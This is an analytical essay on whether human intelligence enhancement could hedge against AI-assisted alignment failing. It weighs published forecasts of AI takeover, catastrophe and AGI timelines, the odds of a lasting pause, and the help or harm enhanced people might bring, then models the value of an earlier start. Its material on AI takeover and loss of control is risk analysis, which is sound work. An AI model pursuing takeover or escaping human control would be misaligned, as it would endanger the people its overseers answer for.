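In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely futures, AI-assisted alignment works in 60, and none of those has a catastrophe. It fails in the other 40, and 35 of those have a catastrophe within 38 years. In the remaining five, the hedge is needed and arrives in time, so the chance of that is 5%.

The 40% chance that alignment fails and the 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 38 years are not independent. Most futures that avoid catastrophe do so because alignment worked, so the hedge isn't needed in them. Multiplying the two figures gives 26%, which is five times too high.

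Using a forecast of when AGI will arrive causes different problems. Many forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so they leave out any halt that a visible failure might provoke. Slow progress also changes the chance of failure, because it gives researchers more time to solve alignment but leaves them with weaker AI assistants.

The kind of failure also matters, because only a visible one is likely to prompt a halt. Jurkovic (2026) comes closest to addressing the conditional question in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*. He considers futures in which the leading company fails to solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI improves AI. He thinks that in a substantial share of these futures, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or drastic slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months.

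### How likely AI-assisted alignment is to fail

Hardly anyone publishes a probability for this. Researchers more often estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which can be lower than the chance of failure because people may notice the failure and stop in time. Some of those estimates also include disasters with other causes, such as misuse.

Some researchers have become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. A group of 26 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that humans will be extinct five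 years after AGI at 2%.

The optimists have two main reasons. Models trained on human text pick up a good understanding of human values, which researchers once feared they would have to instill by trial and error. Companies have also improved their models in fairly small steps, so researchers can make mistakes and learn from them. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, adds that basic methods for having weaker AI supervise stronger AI have worked better than he expected.

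But Greenblatt expects many methods to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Greenblatt thinks the risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, but this is more a target than a forecast because it depends on governments coordinating and spending heavily on safety.

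Several estimates from late 2026 are higher. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, even though he does not think alignment is hopeless. In an August debate covered in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

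Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, doubts that any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. According to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), the hope is that AI systems will find the solution during an intelligence explosion, which is the plan that enhancement would back up.

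Christiano thinks the risk of an AI takeover within a year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and that superintelligence has about a one in three chance of arriving in that year if companies do not slow down. If a takeover would require superintelligence, these estimates imply a chance of roughly 30% or more that people lose control if it arrives that soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

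Another reason to expect trouble is that alignment training depends on human judgement at every stage, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) makes this point and lists five bottlenecks, including people's difficulty verifying work beyond their own expertise. AI assistance could ease that problem, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the assistant.

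The optimists' best evidence comes from models that people can still supervise, so it is good evidence about the next generation or two but much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The pessimists cannot test their view either, since no superintelligent system exists. A probability of failure anywhere from 20% to 80% seems defensible, and 50% is a reasonable central figure.

### How soon dangerous AI might arrive

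Several forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026 because of one report by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

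The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The forecasts below cover different events, so their dates are not directly comparable:

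- Christiano's one in three chance within a year is for AI much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling.
- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.
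- Jurkovic suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence, again without a slowdown.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.
- The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* covers an interview in which Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, put the odds of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. He defined it as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and expected full AGI, which would match even exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. In late November 2026 he gave a higher, provisional estimate of 65% for minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal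 AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.
- Forecasters on Metaculus had a median of June 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI, a lower bar than full AGI. That forecast dates from June 2026, before METR's report.
- Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

Erdil's forecast is the most favorable to the hedge. He gives only a 10–20% chance that, over the next three years, AI will set off a long run of self-improvement without needing much more computing power or data. Kokotajlo, his opponent in the discussion and one of Lifland's coauthors, puts the chance above 50%. Even Erdil's dates have moved a long way since April 2025, when he discussed with Patel why AGI would take another three decades.

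These forecasts are less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single reason for their change, and Jurkovic relies on it too. If METR misread what was happening at one company, several of the forecasts would be wrong together. Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress, however. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) even less. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

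A median does not tell a funder how likely a 38-year delay is. One simple way to extend it is to assume a constant chance each year. With a median of 14 years, the chance that full automation has still not happened halves every 14 years, so after 38 years it is

0.5^(38 ÷ 14) ≈ 15%

The same formula gives about 0.5% with a median of five years. Erdil has not endorsed this extrapolation, and the real distribution may have a longer tail, for example if progress stalls unexpectedly. But the extrapolation shows that the hedge needs much more than a modest delay.

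### Whether AI only copies human skill

Benson-Tilsen does not accept that AGI is probably close, and he objects to anyone putting more than 80% on its arrival within 15 years. In an older essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he guessed at a 3–10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40–45% over the following 45 or so. He used AGI to mean a system that changes the world the way humanity does, by developing its own ways of working things out. Spreading his numbers evenly within each period gives about a two-thirds chance that AGI has still not arrived after 38 years, compared with 15% on Erdil's median.

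Benson-Tilsen's main argument is that today's AI gets most of its skill by copying. Models learned from enormous amounts of writing in which people recorded the results of their own thinking, so they are good at things for which there are many human examples. When a person talks competently about an area of mathematics, we can usually infer that they could recognize the same structure elsewhere or adapt the idea to a different problem. He thinks this inference fails for language models, which need far more data than people do and don't rework their concepts to fit new situations.

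He also argues that coding is not what limits the most important AI research, so AI that speeds up coding should not change anyone's forecast much unless they already thought AGI was close.

The proofs of late 2026 are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the copying argument, because nobody had written down a proof for the models to copy. In ten days of November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and near-simultaneous proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports.

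Benson-Tilsen could reply that a new proof can still be built from old concepts, and that mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check each attempt. Human researchers also still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat. This reply is reasonable, but Benson-Tilsen would be weakening the original position by conceding that AI can go beyond human examples wherever success is easy to check.

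METR's finding bears on his other argument. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers must be getting if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to make up the whole difference, so they must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
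2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labor and from computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, multiplying labor by four only doubles the pace. A pace two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times as much labor.
3. Researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they move faster. After several months of this, the help they need may be nearer ten times.

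Anthropic staff informally reported a productivity gain of about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure, although people often misjudge their own productivity. If AI were speeding up only the unimportant parts of research, it could not have doubled the overall pace. So Benson-Tilsen's claim about coding looks wrong for the kind of progress METR measured.

It may still be right about a different kind, because METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and AI could get much better at those without learning to form new concepts. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but he has become only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

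Some of Benson-Tilsen's case therefore still holds. Erdil's median implies that it is reasonable to doubt an 80% chance of AGI within 15 years. People also still appear to learn from fewer examples than AI does, and they still choose most research directions. But these advantages may not last. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that models lack basic learning abilities but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

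Rejecting confident short timelines is also not enough for a funder to expect the hedge to arrive in time. Even with a 60% chance of AGI within 15 years and a 95% chance within 38, the hedge would almost always be late unless AI development were halted.

If AI is bad at forming new concepts, AI-assisted alignment will probably fail at the conceptual work, and AGI will probably take longer to arrive. Benson-Tilsen's argument therefore helps the hedge most by making it more likely both that the hedge is needed and that it arrives in time. A funder who finds the argument persuasive should raise the two probabilities together.

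### Whether a pause could last long enough

A funder who expects AGI in 2028 can still believe that the hedge will be needed and arrive in time if governments or companies stop AI development soon enough. Interest in slowing down grew quickly in 2026. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September.

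However, most of these proposals call for a much shorter delay than the hedge needs. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes Amodei's call to "slow the pace" of improvement, along with his requests for outside evaluators inside companies and for common safety standards. Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends pauses in which one company stops first and resumes training if its rivals do not follow. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, which could last longer.

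The published probabilities are for treaties, and they are low:

- In June 2026, 29 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 5% chance that the US and China would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030.
- An older Metaculus question asked whether both countries would be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. The forecast was 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035.

The second question's criteria are much easier to meet, since a treaty that only monitored AI would count. Both forecasts predate the September commitments and METR's report, so they may now be too low. Neither covers how long a treaty would last, and nobody appears to have published a probability that a halt will last for decades.

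A halt would be hard to sustain for that long. Christiano worries that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, someone might steal it or the methods behind it. A halt also gets harder to enforce as chips improve. If chips doubled in power every two years, they would be about 500,000 times as powerful after 38 years, so inspectors might have to watch small groups as well as a few giant data centers.

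In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) opposes a pause, arguing that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment and that the money would be hard to bring back once investors lost confidence. On this view, a pause would probably turn into an AI winter (a long period of low funding and slow progress) and last longer than its sponsors intended. That would give the hedge more time to arrive, but chips would still improve during an AI winter, and wolajacy does not show that it would last close to 38 years.

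A visible alignment failure could make a halt much more likely than these forecasts suggest, because it would give governments a specific danger to respond to. A hidden failure would not, so the right probability for a funder is an average over both kinds of failure. This is another reason not to use a treaty forecast unchanged.

### Three illustrative probabilities

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the probability that AI-assisted alignment fails and the world then avoids catastrophe long enough for enhanced people to help. The figures below are illustrations for reprogenetics with a 38-year lead time. "Pessimistic" and "optimistic" describe the hedge's chance of being useful, so the optimistic column assumes a high chance that alignment fails.

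| | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted alignment fails | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Given failure, AI stays too weak for a catastrophe for 38 years | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| If AI does not stay that weak, a halt begins in time | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| The halt lasts long enough | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| No catastrophe for 38 years, given failure | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| **Hedge world** | **0.4%** | **5%** | **32%** |

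The fifth row combines the three above it. In the central case it is 5% + (95% × 25% × 20%), or about 10%. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of failure gives 5%.

The central estimate of 5% for weak AI gives one-third weight to the 15% derived from Erdil's median and almost all the rest to forecasters who expect AGI within a few years. It includes no adjustment for failure because it assumes that the effects of extra research time and weaker AI assistants roughly cancel out. The 25% chance of a halt is the Metaculus figure for a weaker treaty by 2035, and using it assumes that a visible failure would make governments willing to go further. The 20% chance that the halt lasts is a guess that isn't based on any forecast.

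The optimistic column requires a funder to think that alignment will probably fail, that Benson-Tilsen is largely right about AI's limits, and that governments could maintain a halt for decades. Each view has serious defenders. It is harder to hold all three, although the first two support each other.

Greater pessimism about alignment has a limited effect on the estimate. A funder who was certain that AI-assisted alignment would fail would only double the central figure, to 10%. A funder who kept the 50% chance of failure but was sure that any halt would last would raise it to about 14%.

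A shorter lead time also helps. The central estimate of the lead time for brain interfaces is 25 years, if they work at all. The same calculation from Erdil's median gives a 29% chance that full automation takes longer than that, or about 10% at one-third weight. If the chance that a halt lasts long enough also rises from 20% to 30%, the probability of the hedge world goes from 5% to about 8%. The funder would still have to multiply that by the chance that brain interfaces can produce strong enhancement, which could easily cancel the gain.

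## Estimating what enhanced people would change, for better or worse

Enhanced people who arrive in time might prevent a catastrophe, but they might also cause one that would not have happened without them. A funder therefore has to estimate two probabilities and subtract:

net effect = P(they avert a catastrophe) − P(they cause one)

Suppose 70 of 100 hedge worlds would eventually end in catastrophe without enhancement. If enhanced people save 30 of those 70 but ruin 10 of the 30 that would have been fine, catastrophe happens in 50 worlds, so enhancement reduces the risk by 20 percentage points. If they instead save 10 worlds and ruin all 30 that would have been fine, the risk rises by 20 points.

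The probability that enhanced people avert a catastrophe can't be higher than the risk that remains when they start work. If other safety work had already cut that risk to 20%, they could avert a catastrophe in at most 20 worlds out of 100.

### How enhanced people could lower the risk

Advocates care most about the possibility that enhanced people would solve alignment. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this task to Einstein's work on general relativity. Einstein found the right theory from a little evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. Alignment researchers may have to work the same way if the first failure is fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers would notice when they were rationalizing and stop being overconfident in unfamiliar fields. They think solving alignment would take many such people and years or decades of work.

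In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists every reason he can think of that enhancement might raise AI risk, including some he doesn't believe. One is that extra intelligence may help alignment less than it helps AI development. AI developers can run many experiments at once and combine a new training method with existing models. Progress in alignment often means learning that a whole class of solutions fails, and researchers have to absorb that before they know where to look next, so extra people help less. Alignment also requires patience and humility, which IQ predicts less well than it predicts technical skill.

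If that is right, alignment benefits mainly from extremely smart people, while AI development also benefits from somewhat smart ones. Weak enhancement could then do more harm than good. Adding 4 IQ points to many children might increase the number of useful AI engineers without producing anyone who can solve alignment.

Nielsen (*ASI existential risk*, 2025) thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including the power to create other dangerous technologies. If he is right, enhanced people could solve alignment and still not prevent a catastrophe.

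**Sustaining a ban.** Benson-Tilsen suggests in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) that enhanced people might work out how to keep a stronger ban on AGI in force. He also expects AI researchers to lose confidence if many obviously smarter people call their work lethal. That effect could be powerful, but only if the enhanced people agree with him about the danger.

He also argues that smarter leaders of AI companies would be more likely to see the danger and stop. But Amodei estimates a 25% chance of disaster, and Anthropic still builds frontier models. Competition can keep people working on something they already believe is dangerous.

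Much of the work of getting and keeping a ban may not depend on brilliant ideas. Campaigners have to explain the danger to a lot of people, and politicians, most of whom would not be enhanced, need time to absorb it and negotiate.

**Better collective decisions.** *HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that a richer and smarter society would have more attention for the long term and more resources to monitor AI developers. If enhancement were widely available, it would also strengthen the majority who oppose dangerous AI against the minority who build it. Benson-Tilsen's evidence is that life has improved for centuries as societies have become richer. This is weak evidence about AI risk, because the same growth funded nuclear weapons and AI.

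A commenter on *Part 2* doubts that intelligence helps much with strategy. He estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, then lowered this to 6 or 7 million. He pointed out that almost none of them work on AI risk.

But almost nobody of any IQ works on AI risk, so it is more useful to compare rates. Suppose 3,000 people work on AI safety and 300 of them have an IQ above 145. That would be about one in 22,000 people at that level, compared with one in 3 million of everyone else, so people above 145 would be more than a hundred times as likely to work on the problem. They are probably also far more likely to build AI, so a funder would need both rates to learn much from this comparison.

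Enhanced people could reduce demand for AGI, though this seems the weakest of the four routes. If millions of very able people were already delivering the cures, longer lives and cheap goods that AI companies promise, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI. Benson-Tilsen concedes that the effect is "presumably not very large", since many developers want money, power or status. Copying an AI system also costs far less than raising a child, so companies would still have a reason to build AGI.

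### Whether good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones

Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to help on balance, mainly because good outcomes are harder to achieve than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, making an AI that does enormous damage takes less understanding than making one that is reliably good. AI developers can also fail many times and learn from each attempt, whereas people trying to align superintelligence may get only one try. He concludes that extra brainpower should do more to help people achieve good outcomes than bad ones.

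Even if this is true, it may not be enough, because the field that needs fewer ideas is also closer to finishing. Suppose dangerous AI requires 10 more major ideas, alignment requires 50, and each field produces one a year. Dangerous AI then arrives in 10 years and alignment in 50. If enhanced people double the pace of both, dangerous AI arrives in 5 years and alignment in 25, so the catastrophe only comes sooner. In this example, alignment finishes first only if enhancement speeds it up more than five times as much as it speeds up AI development.

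The result changes if governments ban dangerous AI work. Suppose the ban lasts for 30 years after enhanced people arrive, and alignment would take 50 years without their help but 25 years with it. Their help would then allow alignment to be solved before the ban ends. The argument for enhancement is therefore strong if a ban holds, but weak if capabilities research continues alongside alignment research.

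### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) makes another argument for enhancement, based on a check for status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Someone who thinks that raising intelligence would have bad consequences should consider whether lowering it would also be bad. If so, they are claiming that the present level is better than any nearby level. Few of the possible levels can be the best one, so they need to explain why the present one is.

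Benson-Tilsen applies the test to AI in three steps:

1. Making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk.
2. The present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one for avoiding that risk.
3. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce it.

The first step is the weak one because Bostrom and Ord ask about consequences overall, and AI catastrophe is only one of those. If nobody could do advanced mathematics, the world would be poorer and sicker, but it would probably never build superintelligence either. Someone can therefore believe that AI risk rises with intelligence throughout the range. They aren't claiming that the present level is best for AI risk, so the test doesn't apply to them. It works better against someone who thinks that a less able population would build AGI anyway and handle it worse.

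Even those who accept the first step might be able to explain why the present level is best. Bostrom and Ord discuss four possible explanations:

- Evolution may already have found the best level. They reply that modern life makes different demands, and that evolution favors reproduction over welfare.
- Changing the level may cost more than it gains. They reply that the costs come once, while the benefits last.
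- The possible losses may be larger than the possible gains. They reply that unexpected gains could also be huge, and that smarter people could reduce other threats.
- Some ethical views count only benefits to people who will exist anyway. They reply that existing people would benefit too, for example from new cures.

The second explanation is much stronger for AI than for most subjects, because a catastrophe during the transition would be permanent. *Part 2* describes one way this could happen. Governments and professions have adapted to the people they now deal with, and might lose their ability to restrain dangerous technology if those people changed quickly.

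Bostrom and Ord answer worries about transitions with a second thought experiment. A poison in the water supply dulls everyone's mind, and a gene therapy exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and people gradually become smarter than before. Hardly anyone would put the poison back, so the therapy would also have been good if there had never been any poison.

That argument is persuasive for a gradual, moderate gain that everyone shares. Strong enhancement would be a larger change and would at first reach a small group. Bostrom and Ord accept in a footnote that their original test is less decisive for very large changes.

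The test is a good reason not to assume that enhancement is harmful, but it doesn't give either of the two probabilities. Bostrom's later book leaves the question open. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's arguments, lists enhancement both as a possible path to superintelligence and as a way to prepare for controlling it.

### How enhanced people could raise the risk

**Enhanced people could speed up AI development.** Benson-Tilsen distinguishes two kinds of development. One applies enormous computing power to proven ideas, and governments can regulate it because large data centers are easy to find. The other is theoretical research, which people can do with ordinary computers. Enhancement would probably speed up theoretical research more, because it depends more on difficult ideas. Inspectors would also struggle even to define such research. Under a ban, enhanced theorists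 might find ways to build dangerous AI with so little computing power that nobody notices.

Rich companies might also recruit enhanced people. The prospect of enhancement could do harm even before any enhanced people are ready to work, if it leads companies or governments to rush to build AGI before enhanced people can overtake or stop them.

Benson-Tilsen replies to the worry about talent that if society already sends its smartest people to build AGI, that is itself a central source of risk, and fixing it may take more brainpower. He also doubts the sincerity of critics who raise this problem but don't work on it.

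The reply doesn't answer the worry. More brainpower might make the problem worse before eventually fixing it, and a critic can be right about where talent goes without knowing how to redirect it. If 100 enhanced people build AI for every 20 who work on alignment, each alignment researcher has to do more than five times as much good as each AI builder does harm for enhancement to help on balance. That is possible if a few brilliant people can solve the problem, but it isn't a safe assumption.

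The first enhanced people might form a small, close community whose members share the same mistakes and rarely challenge one another. They could become overconfident, and the public might trust them too much. If they decided they could build superintelligence safely, they might persuade governments to let them.

*If Anyone Builds It* accepts that a power grab by enhanced people is a reasonable worry. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is manageable if those people are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence increases slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution.

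Those conditions suit a selected team of adults. Benson-Tilsen assumes instead that anyone can use enhancement, partly because restricting it would be unfair and probably unworkable. Open access makes capture less likely, but it means nobody chooses enhanced people for their altruism. A funder therefore can't count the safety benefits of both a selected team and open access.

**Changed values.** A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* argued that humans have a version of the alignment problem too, because it isn't obvious how to increase a mind's intelligence while keeping its values the same. This concern applies directly to enhancing adults, whose brains already have values. Enhanced children would form their values as they grew up, so those values would depend more on who raised them and how others treated them.

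*Part 2* suggests that early users might be unusually reckless or hostile to regulation, and might pass these traits on to their children. Persecution could also make enhanced people antisocial. Many people with an IQ of 150 are alive and most are not dangerous, so the argument that humans come "pre-aligned" is reassuring at that level. It is much less reassuring for someone seven standard deviations above average, because there is nobody like that to observe.

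Enhanced people might also become more capable without becoming wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. He thinks wisdom is probably harder to increase than intelligence, and hopes that if enough people use enhancement, some will be wise by chance. If one in a hundred is wise enough, a thousand enhanced people would include ten who are, and 990 who are just as capable but not wise enough.

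Some philosophers want to improve people's morals before enhancing their intelligence. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that smarter people would speed up science and so help a malicious few make weapons of mass destruction. A reader of *New cause area* proposed a milder version, in which a charity offers free enhancement to people who also accept moral enhancement.

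There are two main objections to putting moral enhancement first. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that doing so could delay moral enhancement itself, as well as life-saving research, which is the delay that the philosopher John Harris worries about. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) disputes the assumption that the two kinds of enhancement are separate aims. A further difficulty with AI is that well-meaning people could cause the catastrophe through an error in reasoning, which greater kindness would not correct.

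### Putting numbers on the net effect

The balance between help and harm depends on why there was enough time. In the central estimates for reprogenetics, about half of hedge worlds have enough time because AI stays weak for decades, and the other half because a halt lasts.

Enhancement is more dangerous without a halt on AI development. AI companies would still be hiring, and if AI had stayed weak because nobody had the right ideas, enhanced people might supply them. Under a halt, most of the best-paid jobs building AI would be illegal, and alignment researchers would have time to use enhanced people's help. The figures below, which are the author's assumptions, illustrate the difference.

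| | AI stays weak | A halt lasts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced people avert a catastrophe | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| Enhanced people cause a catastrophe | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| **Net reduction in risk** | **10 points** | **20 + 10 = 30 points** | **20 points** |

A funder should also allow for being wrong about the direction. Someone who is 75% confident in a reduction of 20 points, and otherwise expects an increase of 20, should use

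(75% × 20) − (25% × 20) = 10 points

At 50% confidence the expected effect is zero, and enhancement isn't worth buying as insurance however likely the hedge world is.

The estimated chance that enhanced people would avert a catastrophe should go up if today's most gifted scientists make unusual progress when they switch to alignment, or if the ablest researchers prove much better at predicting whether an untested design will work. It should go down if strong mathematicians spend years on the conceptual problems and get no further than anyone else. Evidence that alignment mostly requires experiments would also lower it.

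Career records would help estimate the chance that enhanced people would cause a catastrophe. Researchers could follow winners of mathematics competitions and count how many go on to build AI and how many work on making it safe. A rising share in safety work should lower the estimate, especially if AI salaries stay high. The estimate should rise if small groups with ordinary computers keep finding major improvements in AI, if the genetic variants used for selection also turn out to make people more reckless, or if plans limit enhancement to one government or a few rich families.

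### The cost of a backlash

Harm from enhanced people would come decades from now, but a backlash against enhancement could damage other AI safety work immediately, and in every future, including the great majority in which the hedge never helps. If there is a 5% chance of a future in which the hedge helps, and it lowers risk there by a net 20 percentage points, it lowers overall risk by one point. A backlash that raised risk by about one point in all the other futures would cancel that benefit.

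Some critics already treat AI safety and human enhancement as one cause. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accuses them of hiding a radical transhumanist agenda behind concern about AI safety. The review shows how opponents of a treaty could attack its supporters, though it doesn't show that AI safety has lost any political support. One reader of *New cause area* also warned that discussing eugenics could make the effective altruism community less welcoming and drive away people who would have worked on other problems.

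Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who disagree about enhancement can still work together to stop frontier AI and argue about the rest later. That may satisfy allies who already want a halt, but is less likely to satisfy a politician who has to explain to voters why a group asking for AI regulation also funds research into designer babies. If countries began to quarrel over enhancement, an AI treaty would be harder to negotiate.

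Nobody appears to have measured how much support AI safety work would lose if its funders also funded enhancement. A funder could test this fairly cheaply by describing an AI safety organization to two groups of voters or legislative staff, telling only one group that its main donor also funds enhancement, and comparing their support for its proposals. The loss probably depends most on who the funder is. A donor known for medical research could support work on lab-made eggs without attracting much attention, while the main backer of a campaign for an AI treaty would put that campaign at risk. Hiding the grants would be a bad solution, since their discovery would seem to confirm what critics already say.

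## Calculating what an earlier start is worth

The estimates so far compare a world that gets enhancement with one that never does, but few funders face that choice. Much of the science will probably be funded anyway because people want healthier children, so a safety grant mostly changes how soon enhanced people arrive.

Getting enhanced people ready sooner helps only if the catastrophe would have come after the new date and before the old one. Suppose a grant makes them ready in 2059 instead of 2064. The grant makes no difference if the catastrophe comes in 2035, when they would be too late even with the grant, or in 2090, when they would have been ready without it.

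Benson-Tilsen modeled this in his 2022 essay *The benefit of intervening sooner* (posted as tsvibt). His rule of thumb is that the risk falls by the number of years saved times the yearly chance of catastrophe around the time the plan would finish. If a catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening in each of the next 100 years, and the plan was sure to finish within the century, starting five years sooner would cut the risk by about 5 percentage points. He considers that spread of dates implausible, and his quick estimate for more realistic ones is that saving n years cuts the risk by n/2 or n/3 percentage points.

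### The formula

Nobody knows how long the plan will take, so the full model averages over the possible durations:

gain = ∫₀^∞ f_X(t) × [F_A(t + s₂) − F_A(t + s₁)] dt

- s₁ and s₂ are the earlier and later starting dates, in years from now.
- t is how long the plan takes once it has started, and f_X(t) is the probability density of that duration.
- F_A(t) is the chance that a catastrophe happens within t years from now if nobody carries out the plan.
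- The bracket is the chance that the catastrophe falls between the two finishing dates, t + s₁ and t + s₂.
- The integral adds up these chances over every duration, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

In Benson-Tilsen's main example, the plan starts when an enhancement method becomes available. Enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment for the first 20 years. They then have to complete ten stages of research, one after another, each taking two years on average, so the plan takes 40 years on average. The hazard rate is 5% a year.

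Benson-Tilsen evaluates the integral by computer, but this example also has an exact solution:

1. Write h for the hazard rate and set λ = −ln(1 − h). The chance of getting through t years without a catastrophe is then (1 − h)^t = e^(−λt).
2. The chance that the catastrophe falls between the two finishing dates is e^(−λ(t + s₁)) − e^(−λ(t + s₂)), which equals (e^(−λs₁) − e^(−λs₂)) × e^(−λt). Only the last factor depends on the duration, so only that factor needs averaging.
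3. The duration is 20 years plus ten independent stages, so the average of e^(−λt) is a product of separate averages. The fixed 20 years contribute e^(−20λ). Each stage has an exponential distribution with a mean of two years and contributes ∫₀^∞ ½e^(−x/2) × e^(−λx) dx = 1 ÷ (1 + 2λ).

Multiplying these together gives

gain = (e^(−λs₁) − e^(−λs₂)) × e^(−20λ) × (1 + 2λ)^(−10)

At a 5% hazard rate, λ is 0.0513. Starting in 5 years instead of 10 is then worth

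0.175 × 0.358 × 0.377 = 0.0236

or about 2.4 percentage points, which Benson-Tilsen gives as 0.023. The first factor is the chance that the catastrophe comes between years 5 and 10, which would be the whole gain if the plan worked instantly. The second is the chance of getting through the 20 years of waiting, and the third is the chance of getting through the research. Together, the last two remove about 86% of the gain.

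He also gives values of 4.2 points for starting in 5 years instead of 15, 1.8 for 10 instead of 15, and 3.2 for 10 instead of 20. Starting five years earlier is worth less when the start date is further away, because the catastrophe is more likely to have happened already. The central estimate is that the first parents will be able to use strong reprogenetics in 14 years. Cutting that to 9 would be worth 1.9 points in this model.

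### Other hazard rates

The forecasts that supply the hazard rate vary widely, so the table shows the value of starting in 5 years instead of 10 at different hazard rates. Everything else is the same as in the example.

| Hazard rate | Even chance of a catastrophe within | Gain from starting five years sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 3.1 points |
| 2% | 34 years | 3.9 points |
| 3% | 23 years | 3.7 points |
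| 5% | 14 years | 2.4 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 0.43 points |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.006 points |

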